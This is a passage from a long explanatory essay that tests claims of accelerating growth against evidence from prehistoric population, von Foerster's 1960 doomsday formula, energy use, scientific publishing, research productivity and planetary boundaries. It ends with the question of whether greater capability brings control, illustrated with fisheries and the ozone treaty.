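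Songs and stories may also last a very long time. In 2016 Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places on the Australian coast that seem to describe the sea flooding land more than 7,000 years ago. Sceptics reply that people could have invented some of these stories later to explain the shape of the coast. If the stories are that old, oral memory can keep λ very low for at least some kinds of knowledge.

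The case for Göbekli Tepe is much weaker. Hunter-gatherers began building its circles of carved stone pillars around 9500 BC, and wild ancestors of einkorn wheat grew nearby. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavations until his death in 2014, also thought the site had encouraged farming, but he suggested this was because the large gatherings of builders needed more food.

Later excavators found houses, channels for collecting rainwater and thousands of grinding tools, but no domesticated crops, so people probably lived there and processed wild cereals. The carvings mostly show animals such as snakes, foxes and scorpions, with hardly any plants. A carved scorpion could in principle remind someone when to sow, but it would also suit a shrine or a meeting house, and nobody has found evidence that distinguishes these uses.

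People also started farming independently in places such as China and New Guinea, where archaeologists have found no comparable monuments from before farming. In Australia, Aboriginal people used songlines to manage land, water and wild plants, and most continued to hunt and gather.

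## What records of population, energy, science and technology show

Growth rates are easier to calculate from counts of people, fuel and publications than from stone tools, although the oldest counts are partly guesses. The population record is the longest, and it led to the most famous forecast of infinite growth.

### The 1960 formula for population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve to them:

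N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is very close to 1, so this is almost the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. At 2026.87 the formula divides by zero and N becomes infinite. That date is Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The exact day was partly a joke, since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population.

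| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.095 | 0.3 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 (start) | 205 | 8.3 |

The recorded population figures for 1700, 1805, 1927 and 1987 come from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, those for AD 1, 1960 and 1974 from Johansen and Sornette, and those for 2000 and 2020 from the United Nations. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the current population as 8.3 billion.

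From 1700 to 1987, the formula is within about 15 per cent of the recorded population. For a while it did better than professional demographers. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, writes that standard projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

The formula does much worse for the earliest dates. It gives 95 million people for AD 1, about a third of Johansen and Sornette's figure. Johansen and Sornette estimate that population then took more than 1,600 years to double, but the formula makes it more than quadruple in that time. So the curve describes only about three centuries well, although von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that it described two thousand years.

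### When and why population left the curve

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates world population's departure from the formula to around 1993. Umpleby wrote in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that it still was in 1994. Current UN estimates fall below the formula between 1994 and 1995.

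The growth rate had fallen below the one the formula requires much earlier, in about 1975. To stay on the curve, population has to grow at a rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. According to Our World in Data, the actual rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963 and is 0.9 per cent today. When the rate first fell short, population was about 13 per cent above the curve, so the total took almost another twenty years to fall below it.

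Growth slowed because people had fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the German population researcher Frank Swiaczny says the average woman had four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 now. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* lists five common explanations: family planning, more education for women, better access to contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which lets parents have the family they want with fewer births.

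Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that halving the birth rate would stop population growth. But there are still 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year, according to Our World in Data. Swiaczny attributes the continued growth to the large generations born earlier, who are now having children, and to people living longer. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) cites a UN scenario with low birth rates in which it peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053.

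This slowdown counts against the idea that growth follows a law of acceleration. It doesn't fit Verhulst's equation very well either, since birth rates fell most in countries where food was becoming more plentiful. It fits Kremer's fuller model, in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

### Why a fit of 99.9 per cent can mislead

Korotayev and Malkov fitted a hyperbola to world population from AD 1 to 1973. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is 0.9991. For world output over the same period, they used:

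G = 17.75 million/(2006 − t)²

Here G is output in billions of 1990 dollars. This curve has a feedback exponent of 1.5 and an R² of 0.9986. With slightly more precise constants, it becomes infinite on 23 July 2005.

R² makes these fits look almost perfect, but it depends mostly on the largest numbers, which are all recent. For AD 1, the formula gives an output of about $4 billion, while the estimate used in the fits, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, is about $100 billion. The formula is too low by a factor of more than 20, but an error of $96 billion hardly affects R² when output in 1973 was about $16,000 billion. The early estimate isn't reliable anyway, because Maddison got it by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence.

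The date at which the fitted curves reach infinity is also very uncertain. Korotayev and Malkov's population curve reaches it in 2014 and von Foerster's in 2026. Johansen and Sornette's simplest fit gives 2078, and their fit with regular oscillations around the trend gives 2052, plus or minus ten years. They warn that many different curves fit the figures almost equally well.

### Kremer's test over a million years

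Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990 to test his model's prediction that larger populations grow faster. He found that they did, until population growth slowed in recent decades.

The table uses some of Kremer's population figures. The last column shows the constant a for simple hyperbolic growth, in which a population x grows at the rate ax². It is expressed as the percentage growth per year for each billion people. If one hyperbola described the whole period, a would stay the same throughout.

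| Period | Population | Growth per year | Growth per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | 0.0003% | 1.0% |
| 300,000 to 10,000 BC | 1 million to 4 million | 0.0005% | 0.26% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 170 million to 900 million | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| 1800 to 1990 | 900 million to 5.3 billion | 0.9% | 0.49% |

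The growth rate rises about 3,000-fold, while the last column varies less than tenfold and has no clear trend. This supports Kremer's idea as a rough rule, but the column varies too much to fit a single curve. Birchenall similarly argues that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated from population growth since farming began would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The model also can't predict disasters. World population hardly changed between 1200 and 1400, when Mongol invasions and the Black Death killed tens of millions.

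The prehistoric figures are much less reliable than they look. Kremer took them mainly from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied assumed densities of hunter-gatherers by the area they could have lived in. The first two rows, which cover 99 per cent of the period, therefore depend largely on assumptions about how hunter-gatherers lived rather than on counts.

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions needs only one set of population figures. Rising seas at the end of the ice age separated five landmasses, which then had little or no contact. If more people produce more ideas, the largest landmass, which started with the most people, should have had the best technology and the densest population around 1500, when Europeans began to connect the five.

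| Landmass | People per square kilometre in 1500 |
|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 0.37 |
| Australia | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0 |

The order is close to what Kremer expected. The people of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years earlier. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, but much of the mainland is desert.

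But five cases can't rule out other explanations. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and people reached the Americas much later than Eurasia. The figure for the Americas also assumes only 14 million inhabitants. Some later estimates are around 55 million, which would raise the density to about 1.4. The Americas would still rank second, but the gap with first place would be much smaller.

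### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His model included random shocks that could speed up or slow down later growth, whereas earlier hyperbolic models had treated any departure from the curve as an error. So he could measure how surprising growth was in each period. Growth accelerated overall, and in half of the simulated futures output became infinite by 2047. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth in recent decades has been slower.

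Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned the evidence for this kind of model in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that most figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated steadily. Growth might instead have been roughly exponential for long periods, with jumps in the growth rate when people took up farming and industry. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had found that three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) fitted estimates of world output well, with each mode about a hundred times faster than the last.

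Published estimates of early population vary widely. The US Census Bureau has collected figures of 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC and 170 to 400 million for AD 1. The two population histories calculated below both stay within these ranges.

| | 10,000 BC | 5000 BC | AD 1 | Growth per year before and after 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 million | 17 million | 290 million | 0.057%, then 0.057% |
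| Accelerating | 4 million | 5 million | 170 million | 0.004%, then 0.07% |

Published estimates are therefore compatible both with exponential growth for ten thousand years and with a growth rate that rose to about 16 times its initial value. Estimates of output don't help much, because for these dates they are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person.

Radiocarbon dates give archaeologists more direct evidence, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. In 2016 Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly estimated that hunter-gatherer populations in what is now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, about the same rate as European farming societies. If that was true elsewhere, farming didn't raise the long-run growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with either Kremer's theory or the idea of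 a jump in growth. However, the result depends on correcting for the loss of older remains, which can look like population growth in the data.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, treats history as a series of "hard steps", each very unlikely in any given period. With six steps, Naudé dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, after which growth reinforced itself. This fits the idea of a jump, but the number of steps is assumed.

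The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko adapted an equation that describes the behaviour of glass to model population growth. Ta Nea's *Σενάριο σοκ για το 2064* (2026) reports that the equation reproduces the main patterns of 12,000 years of population growth. One parameter determines whether growth is explosive, exponential or slower. Since 1970, growth has followed a "stretched exponential", in which the proportional growth rate keeps falling. But the equation can fit several kinds of growth much more easily because the parameter can change between periods, and it doesn't explain why people started having fewer children. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Zaccone and Trachenko also calculate that population could halve by about 2064 if environmental crises reduced the number of people the Earth can support to 2 billion.

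There is much more agreement about the recent past. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, and has grown by an average of roughly 3 per cent a year since then. Growth hasn't accelerated over the last fifty years, even if it did for thousands of years before that.

### Energy use

Energy use followed a similar path. The table's figures up to 2000 are approximate, draw largely on reconstructions by the energy historian Vaclav Smil, and include firewood and other traditional fuels. The 2025 figure is calculated from Wood Mackenzie's forecast that consumption will rise by 8 per cent to a peak of 717 exajoules in 2035. An exajoule is a billion billion joules.

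| Year | Energy use (exajoules) | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 20 | |
| 1900 | 44 | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 103 | 1.7% |
| 1970 | 235 | 4% |
| 2000 | 440 | 2% |
| 2025 | 664 | 1.6% |
| 2035 (forecast) | 717 | 0.8% |
| 2060 (forecast) | 672 | −0.3% |

Growth accelerated for 170 years and has since slowed, so neither a single exponential nor a hyperbola fits the whole series. With the forecasts added, the series would look like an S-curve that declines slightly after its peak. But Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, is forecasting decades ahead, and the peak it predicts depends on assumptions about population, electric vehicles and much else.

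Slower population growth explains only part of the change. Energy use per person rose from about 41 billion joules a year in 1950 to 64 billion in 1970, or 2.2 per cent a year. It then grew by only 0.4 per cent a year, reaching about 81 billion joules by 2025.

The modern energy figures are fairly good because companies measure the fuel and electricity they sell. In 1800, almost all the energy in the table came from wood, straw and dung, which nobody measured, so historians estimate it from how much a household probably burned. Energy use is also an imperfect measure of capability, because lamps and engines now do more with the same amount of energy.

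### Scientific publications

The number of scientific papers comes closest to the exponential growth that Hall claims for knowledge. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz combined publication counts from four databases, going back to the beginnings of modern science. They found that publications grew by an average of 4.1 per cent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. At that rate, the annual number grows about 170,000-fold over three centuries.

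Growth wasn't perfectly steady. Models with four or five periods, each with its own growth rate, fitted better than a single exponential. The changes in rate coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Since the early 1950s the rate has been about 5 per cent a year, so growth has accelerated somewhat, but not nearly enough to be hyperbolic.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price predicted that the exponential growth of science would have to level off into an S-curve, because otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people. His arithmetic was right, but the number of papers kept growing exponentially for more than half a century.

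It is much less clear that knowledge grew at the same rate. Databases probably miss a larger share of old publications than of new ones, which would make growth look faster than it was. Universities also reward researchers for publishing more papers, so they may split one result across several papers. And a paper that repeats a known finding counts as much as the one that reported the discovery of penicillin. If the number of papers grows mainly because there are more scientists, it measures research effort better than the knowledge that research produces.

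### How fast different technologies improve

Technology costs measure results more directly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined the costs and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and sources of energy. They compared several formulas by using earlier data to predict later costs. The two best were:

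- Moore's law in a general form: costs fall by a fixed percentage every year.
- Wright's law: costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law did slightly better. It also implies that progress depends on how fast cumulative production grows. Suppose that every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. If cumulative production grows by 10 per cent a year, the cost falls by about 3 per cent a year. If it grows by 40 per cent, the cost falls by about 10 per cent, and if production stops, the cost stops falling. Under Moore's law, the cost would keep falling over time even if production stopped.

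The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. Even where Wright's law fits, causation can run in both directions, because people buy more when prices fall.

Rates of improvement vary widely. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by Farmer and François Lafond, uses a similar collection of technologies. The cost of a transistor fell by almost 40 per cent a year, halving in less than a year and a half. The price of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year, halving in about seven years. The price of milk fell by only about 2 per cent a year, halving in about 35 years. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has shown no clear downward trend since the late nineteenth century.

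Progress in information technology may even have accelerated. In 2011 Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues found that the performance of storing, sending and processing information had improved faster than exponentially over the long run, as Kurzweil claimed for computing. But progress in transistors doesn't show how quickly milk or coal would get cheaper. The collections probably also overstate typical progress, because people are more likely to keep long price records for technologies that succeeded.

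### How many researchers does steady progress take?

A steady rate of improvement can hide a large increase in effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the two in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing each year's proportional improvement by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, to allow for equipment and other costs.

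The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind this rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The paper also reports falling research productivity in farming and medicine. For the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

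A modern chip researcher adds more transistors than earlier researchers did, but makes a smaller percentage improvement, and exponential growth depends on the percentage. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. The number added each year has therefore also risen about 3 million times, and the number added per researcher about 165,000 times.

Bloom and colleagues' results also give rough values for f, the exponent that describes how much existing knowledge helps research. Assuming that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, f is about 0.8 for computer chips and about −2.1 for the US economy. Both values are below 1, so proportional growth would slow in both cases if the number of researchers stayed constant. The large difference between the values is another reason not to treat computing as typical.

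The value of f for the whole economy, −2.1, is hard to reconcile with Kremer's account of the past. In his model, with α at 2/3, population growth adds 3 to the feedback exponent. If f had always been −2.1, the exponent would have been only 0.9 and growth wouldn't have accelerated. Either research used to be easier, or a value from modern America is a poor guide to villages where farmers did the inventing.

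### Disputes over research productivity

Some economists, including Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt in 2007, think research productivity has fallen less than it appears to. They argue that a larger economy has more products, so researchers are spread more thinly, and the effort spent on each product might stay constant even as the total rises. This could explain some of the fall across the whole economy, but not the fall for computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues followed one kind of product and still found an 18-fold increase in research effort.

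Researchers also sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries. Jones allows for this with a value of 3/4 for m, at which 18 times as many researchers would produce only about nine times as many ideas. Research productivity in computer chips would then have fallen by about 5 per cent a year instead of 6.8, so duplication would explain only about a quarter of the decline.

The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has tended to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. A worker who makes ten chairs a day might make 11 after ten years and 12 after twenty. Each gain is one chair, but the second is a smaller percentage. If research is judged by percentage growth, a constant number of researchers could therefore look less productive every decade while contributing just as much. This is a reasonable objection, but it explains only part of the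 American figures. US productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s. The absolute gain per year has less than doubled, while research effort has risen 23-fold, so each unit of effort produces less than a tenth as much absolute improvement as it did then.

Countries increased their research effort by educating more people and putting a larger share of them into research, but that share can't rise above 100 per cent. If the population stops growing as well, progress will slow unless something else can do the research.

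### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure whether researchers are making different kinds of discoveries, which a count of researchers doesn't show. They considered a paper disruptive if it replaced the work it built on. Biologists who cited the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, for example, did not also cite the older theories it had made obsolete.

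They used a score called the CD index. For each paper, they took the later works that cited the paper, its references or both within five years, and calculated:

CD = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its references)/(all these works)

If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the paper completely displaces its predecessors.

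The average disruptiveness score of about 25 million papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. For 3.9 million US patents, it fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. But the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed fairly constant, so on this measure important discoveries became a smaller share of new work without becoming less frequent.

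In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of the decline came from missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show whether later works cite those references. Any such paper that is cited gets a score of 1, the maximum for disruptiveness. These gaps are more common for older papers.

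Suppose a paper scores 1 if the database has no references for it and 0 otherwise. If references are missing for 10 per cent of old papers and 1 per cent of new ones, the average score falls by 90 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.01, even though science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues found that the decline in the real data largely disappeared when they removed works without recorded references. They also found that a fault in plotting software had omitted works that scored 1 from a published graph, which made the problem harder to notice.

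Reference lists have also become longer, which can lower the score. When a paper cites 40 earlier works instead of ten, later authors who cite it have more chances to cite one of those works too. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that this "citation inflation" makes comparisons between distant decades unreliable.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that some works really do have no references, and that the decline remained after they excluded or adjusted for such works. Checking the original pages of a random sample of old papers would show how many of those recorded without references really have none. Even a real decline in the score would be weaker evidence of slowing progress than Bloom and colleagues' results, because citation habits can change without any change in what scientists discover.

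## Whether greater capability means greater control of a planet

People have greatly increased their effect on the Earth by burning more fuel and applying more technology. A larger effect is not enough to support Hall's last claim, because control means bringing part of the planet to a chosen state and keeping it there.

### How much people have altered the Earth

To estimate how much plant growth people take, researchers can calculate how much plants would grow on land if there were no people, then subtract what is left for wild ecosystems after farming, grazing, logging and building. Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026) reports that people now take about a quarter of this potential growth. In 2013 Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues found that the share had risen from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005. Population quadrupled over those 95 years and economic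 output grew 17-fold, but the share only about doubled because farmers were getting much more food from each hectare.

The mass of human-made things has grown faster. *Evolutionary principles shape the health of humanity as a planetary-scale organism* (Jacob and Pourdavood, 2025) notes that it now exceeds the mass of all living things. The paper relies on a 2020 study by Emily Elhacham and colleagues, who used records of materials to add up the mass of buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use. They compared the total with estimates of the dry mass of plants, animals and microbes, and found that the two became equal, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years.

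In 1900 human-made mass was about 3 per cent of living mass. It has therefore doubled about five times in 120 years, and recently about every 20 years. Of the measures here, this is the closest to steady exponential growth, but most of the mass is concrete, gravel and similar materials, and a tonne of gravel adds as much to the total as a tonne of microchips.

People have also altered more than half of the Earth's land, according to *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022). One study it cites, from 2012, adds up the areas of farmland, pasture, managed forest, towns and mines. The share depends heavily on what counts as "altered". In 2021 Erle Ellis and colleagues estimated that people already lived on, and so influenced, nearly three-quarters of the land 12,000 years ago. The share is above half by either definition, so it can't double.

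The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy it absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. Researchers estimate it from the heat building up in the oceans, land, ice and air, and compare the result with satellite measurements. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* gives an average of 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–18 and 1.12 for 2013–25. The midpoints of those periods are seven years apart, so at that pace the imbalance would double in about 14 years, but two overlapping averages can't show that the pace is steady.

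The Earth's energy imbalance, 1.12 watts per square metre, is smaller than the heat that greenhouse gases trap, which Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* puts at more than 4 watts per square metre. It is smaller because air pollution reflects some sunlight and the Earth radiates more heat now that it is warmer. Even so, the imbalance over the whole surface comes to about 570 trillion watts, roughly 27 times the power that people use, which makes people's largest effect on the planet's heat an unintended one.

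### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by their energy use. In the version that Frank and colleagues describe, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy that reaches its planet, a Type II uses all the energy of its star, and a Type III uses all the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added a formula for the steps between types:

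K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10

Here P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Sagan set Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, which is less than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People now use about 21 trillion watts, so K is about 0.73, up from about 0.58 in 1800. Each rise of 0.1 requires ten times as much power, so exponential growth in energy use would raise K by the same amount every year. K actually rose faster after 1950 than before, and has risen more slowly since 2000.

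A civilisation can rank high on the scale without any control over its planet. In Balbi and Lingam's model, if people reached 10¹⁶ watts by building nuclear power stations on Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 6°C. Frank and colleagues think energy use alone is a poor guide to how a civilisation will develop, because using energy may damage the conditions the civilisation depends on.

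### What a regulator needs

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of the study of control systems, stated that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that require different treatment. He called this the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a museum has to keep a painting at 20°C, and eight kinds of weather would each push the room to a different temperature. With eight settings for heating and cooling, one for each kind of weather, the staff can always restore 20°C. With only two settings, they will end up with at least four different temperatures over the year. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes. The staff also have to find out which kind of weather they face before it damages the painting.

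New technology can raise both the number of disturbances a society faces (D) and the number of responses it has (R). If a society starts with 100 disturbances and 50 responses, the minimum number of outcomes is two. If it later faces 1,000 disturbances and has 250 responses, the minimum is four, so it has less control even though it has five times as many responses.

Synthetic chemicals may be a real case of this. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues found that companies had registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for production and use, far more than regulators have tested thoroughly. But regulators can reduce the number of disturbances by banning a whole group of chemicals, or by requiring tests before a company sells anything new, so they don't need a separate remedy for every chemical.

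### The ozone layer and greenhouse gases

Governments used bans of this kind to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. The main threat was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The table compares this effort with the response to greenhouse gases. The latest figures for emissions and warming are from Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026).

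| Step | Ozone layer | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. | Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Continuous measurements of the gas began in 1958. |
| Deciding | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on production, and every country eventually joined. | The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a goal of well below 2°C of warming, and preferably 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own cuts. |
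| Acting | Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers. | Emissions reached a record 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024. |
| Correcting | Governments tightened the limits several times. In 2018 monitoring revealed new emissions of a banned CFC, much of it from eastern China, and these soon fell again. | Countries submit new pledges every five years. Warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and will probably pass 1.5°C in about four years. |

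Even the ozone layer hasn't yet reached the state governments chose. CFCs remain in the air for decades, and a 2022 international assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that the recovery has slowed. But governments chose a target, changed what people were doing and responded when measurements showed a problem. This is much closer to how a thermostat controls temperature than to merely altering the atmosphere.

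Greater capability doesn't explain why people have dealt with CFCs more successfully than with greenhouse gases. When countries agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, people had less energy, computing power and scientific knowledge than they do now, and they had understood the greenhouse effect long before they knew that CFCs damage ozone. But CFCs were much easier to replace economically than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

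Climate policy has had some effect. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with projections of more than 3°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. But countries are very likely to miss the agreement's 1.5°C goal. Health Policy Watch's *Planet on course to permanently breach 1.5C* reports that, at the start of 2026, people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of meeting it. They emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, so that allowance would last about three years.

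The first step, knowing, could also become harder. Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025) reports that NASA will soon retire the six satellite instruments that measure the energy imbalance, and plans to launch only one replacement, in 2027. If the replacement failed in the early 2030s, researchers could still measure heat in the oceans, but they could no longer directly measure the energy entering and leaving the planet.

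### Seven of nine planetary boundaries

Ozone and climate are two of nine "planetary boundaries" that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. For each of nine processes that help keep the Earth stable, researchers choose one or two indicators and set a limit beyond which they think the risk of serious damage starts to rise. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

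Down To Earth lists four planetary boundaries in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic chemicals and other new substances. Changes to land, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. The climate boundary, for example, sets a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the level is 426. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), all seven are at their worst recorded levels. Only ozone and airborne particles, which are within their limits worldwide, have improved in the past decade.

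Crossing a boundary doesn't mean immediate disaster, and some of the limits are disputed. In 2012 researchers at the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued that six of the nine processes had no known global threshold. Land clearance, for instance, may do most of its harm locally. Scientists, not governments, chose most of the limits, so exceeding one doesn't always mean that people tried to control something and failed.

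An improvement in one part of the planet can upset another. Governments cut airborne particles mainly to protect people's lungs. But the particles also reflect sunlight, and Quanta Magazine reports that cleaner air is one reason the Earth now absorbs more energy. To control several parts of the planet at once, people need enough responses and have to coordinate them.

### How better fishing boats can produce fewer fish

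Rivals may find such coordination difficult even when they all understand the problem. Suppose ten boats share a bay that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. When fish are scarce, their numbers grow by 40 per cent a year, and growth slows as the bay fills up, as in Verhulst's equation. If x is the tonnes of fish and h is the share that all the boats together catch each year:

dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x/1,000) − hx

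Frank and Sullivan (2013), in *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, use an equation of this kind for an intelligent species that harvests a renewable energy source, such as trees. In the bay, the stock settles at 1,000 × (1 − h/0.4) tonnes.

At first each boat catches 2 per cent of the fish a year, so h is 20 per cent. Then better sonar becomes available, which raises a boat's share to 3 per cent. The table shows the yearly catches once the stock has settled.

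| Boats with sonar | Fish in the bay (tonnes) | Catch of a boat with sonar (tonnes) | Catch of a boat without it (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 475 | 14.25 | 9.5 | 99.75 |
| 9 | 275 | 8.25 | 5.5 | 79.75 |
| 10 | 250 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

The first owner to buy sonar catches over 40 per cent more. The last owner's catch also rises when she buys it, from 5.5 tonnes to 7.5. Yet once all ten owners have sonar, each catches a quarter less than when none of them had it. If still better equipment raised each boat's share to 4 per cent, the fish would eventually disappear.

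Each boat has become more capable, but the owners have lost control of the stock. This counts directly against Hall's expectation that competition for resources will produce both capability and control. It also weakens the feedback that drives growth. In the earlier model, where resources are proportional to knowledge raised to the power b, b is about −0.7 if a 50 per cent gain in fishing ability leads to a 25 per cent smaller catch.

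The sonar would be useful if the owners could agree on a limit. They could each fish for two-thirds as long, keep the stock at 500 tonnes and still catch 100 tonnes a year between them. But any owner who secretly fished full-time would gain at the others' expense, so the agreement would need monitoring and penalties. Countries face a similar temptation with fossil fuels, because each one benefits from the fuel it burns but shares the warming with everyone else.

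Putting one authority in charge doesn't always solve the problem. Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland in 1977, after foreign fleets had fished them heavily for years. Its officials then overestimated how many cod were left and set the catch limits too high, and in 1992 they had to close the fishery. The United Nations' food agency classed about 35 per cent of the world's marine fish stocks as overfished in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 1974. Most stocks are still within sustainable limits, so better boats don't make collapse inevitable.

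### Can people direct their technology?

Deutsch is the most optimistic about control. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of physics allow. He reasons that anything that always prevented a transformation, no matter what people knew, would itself be a law of nature.

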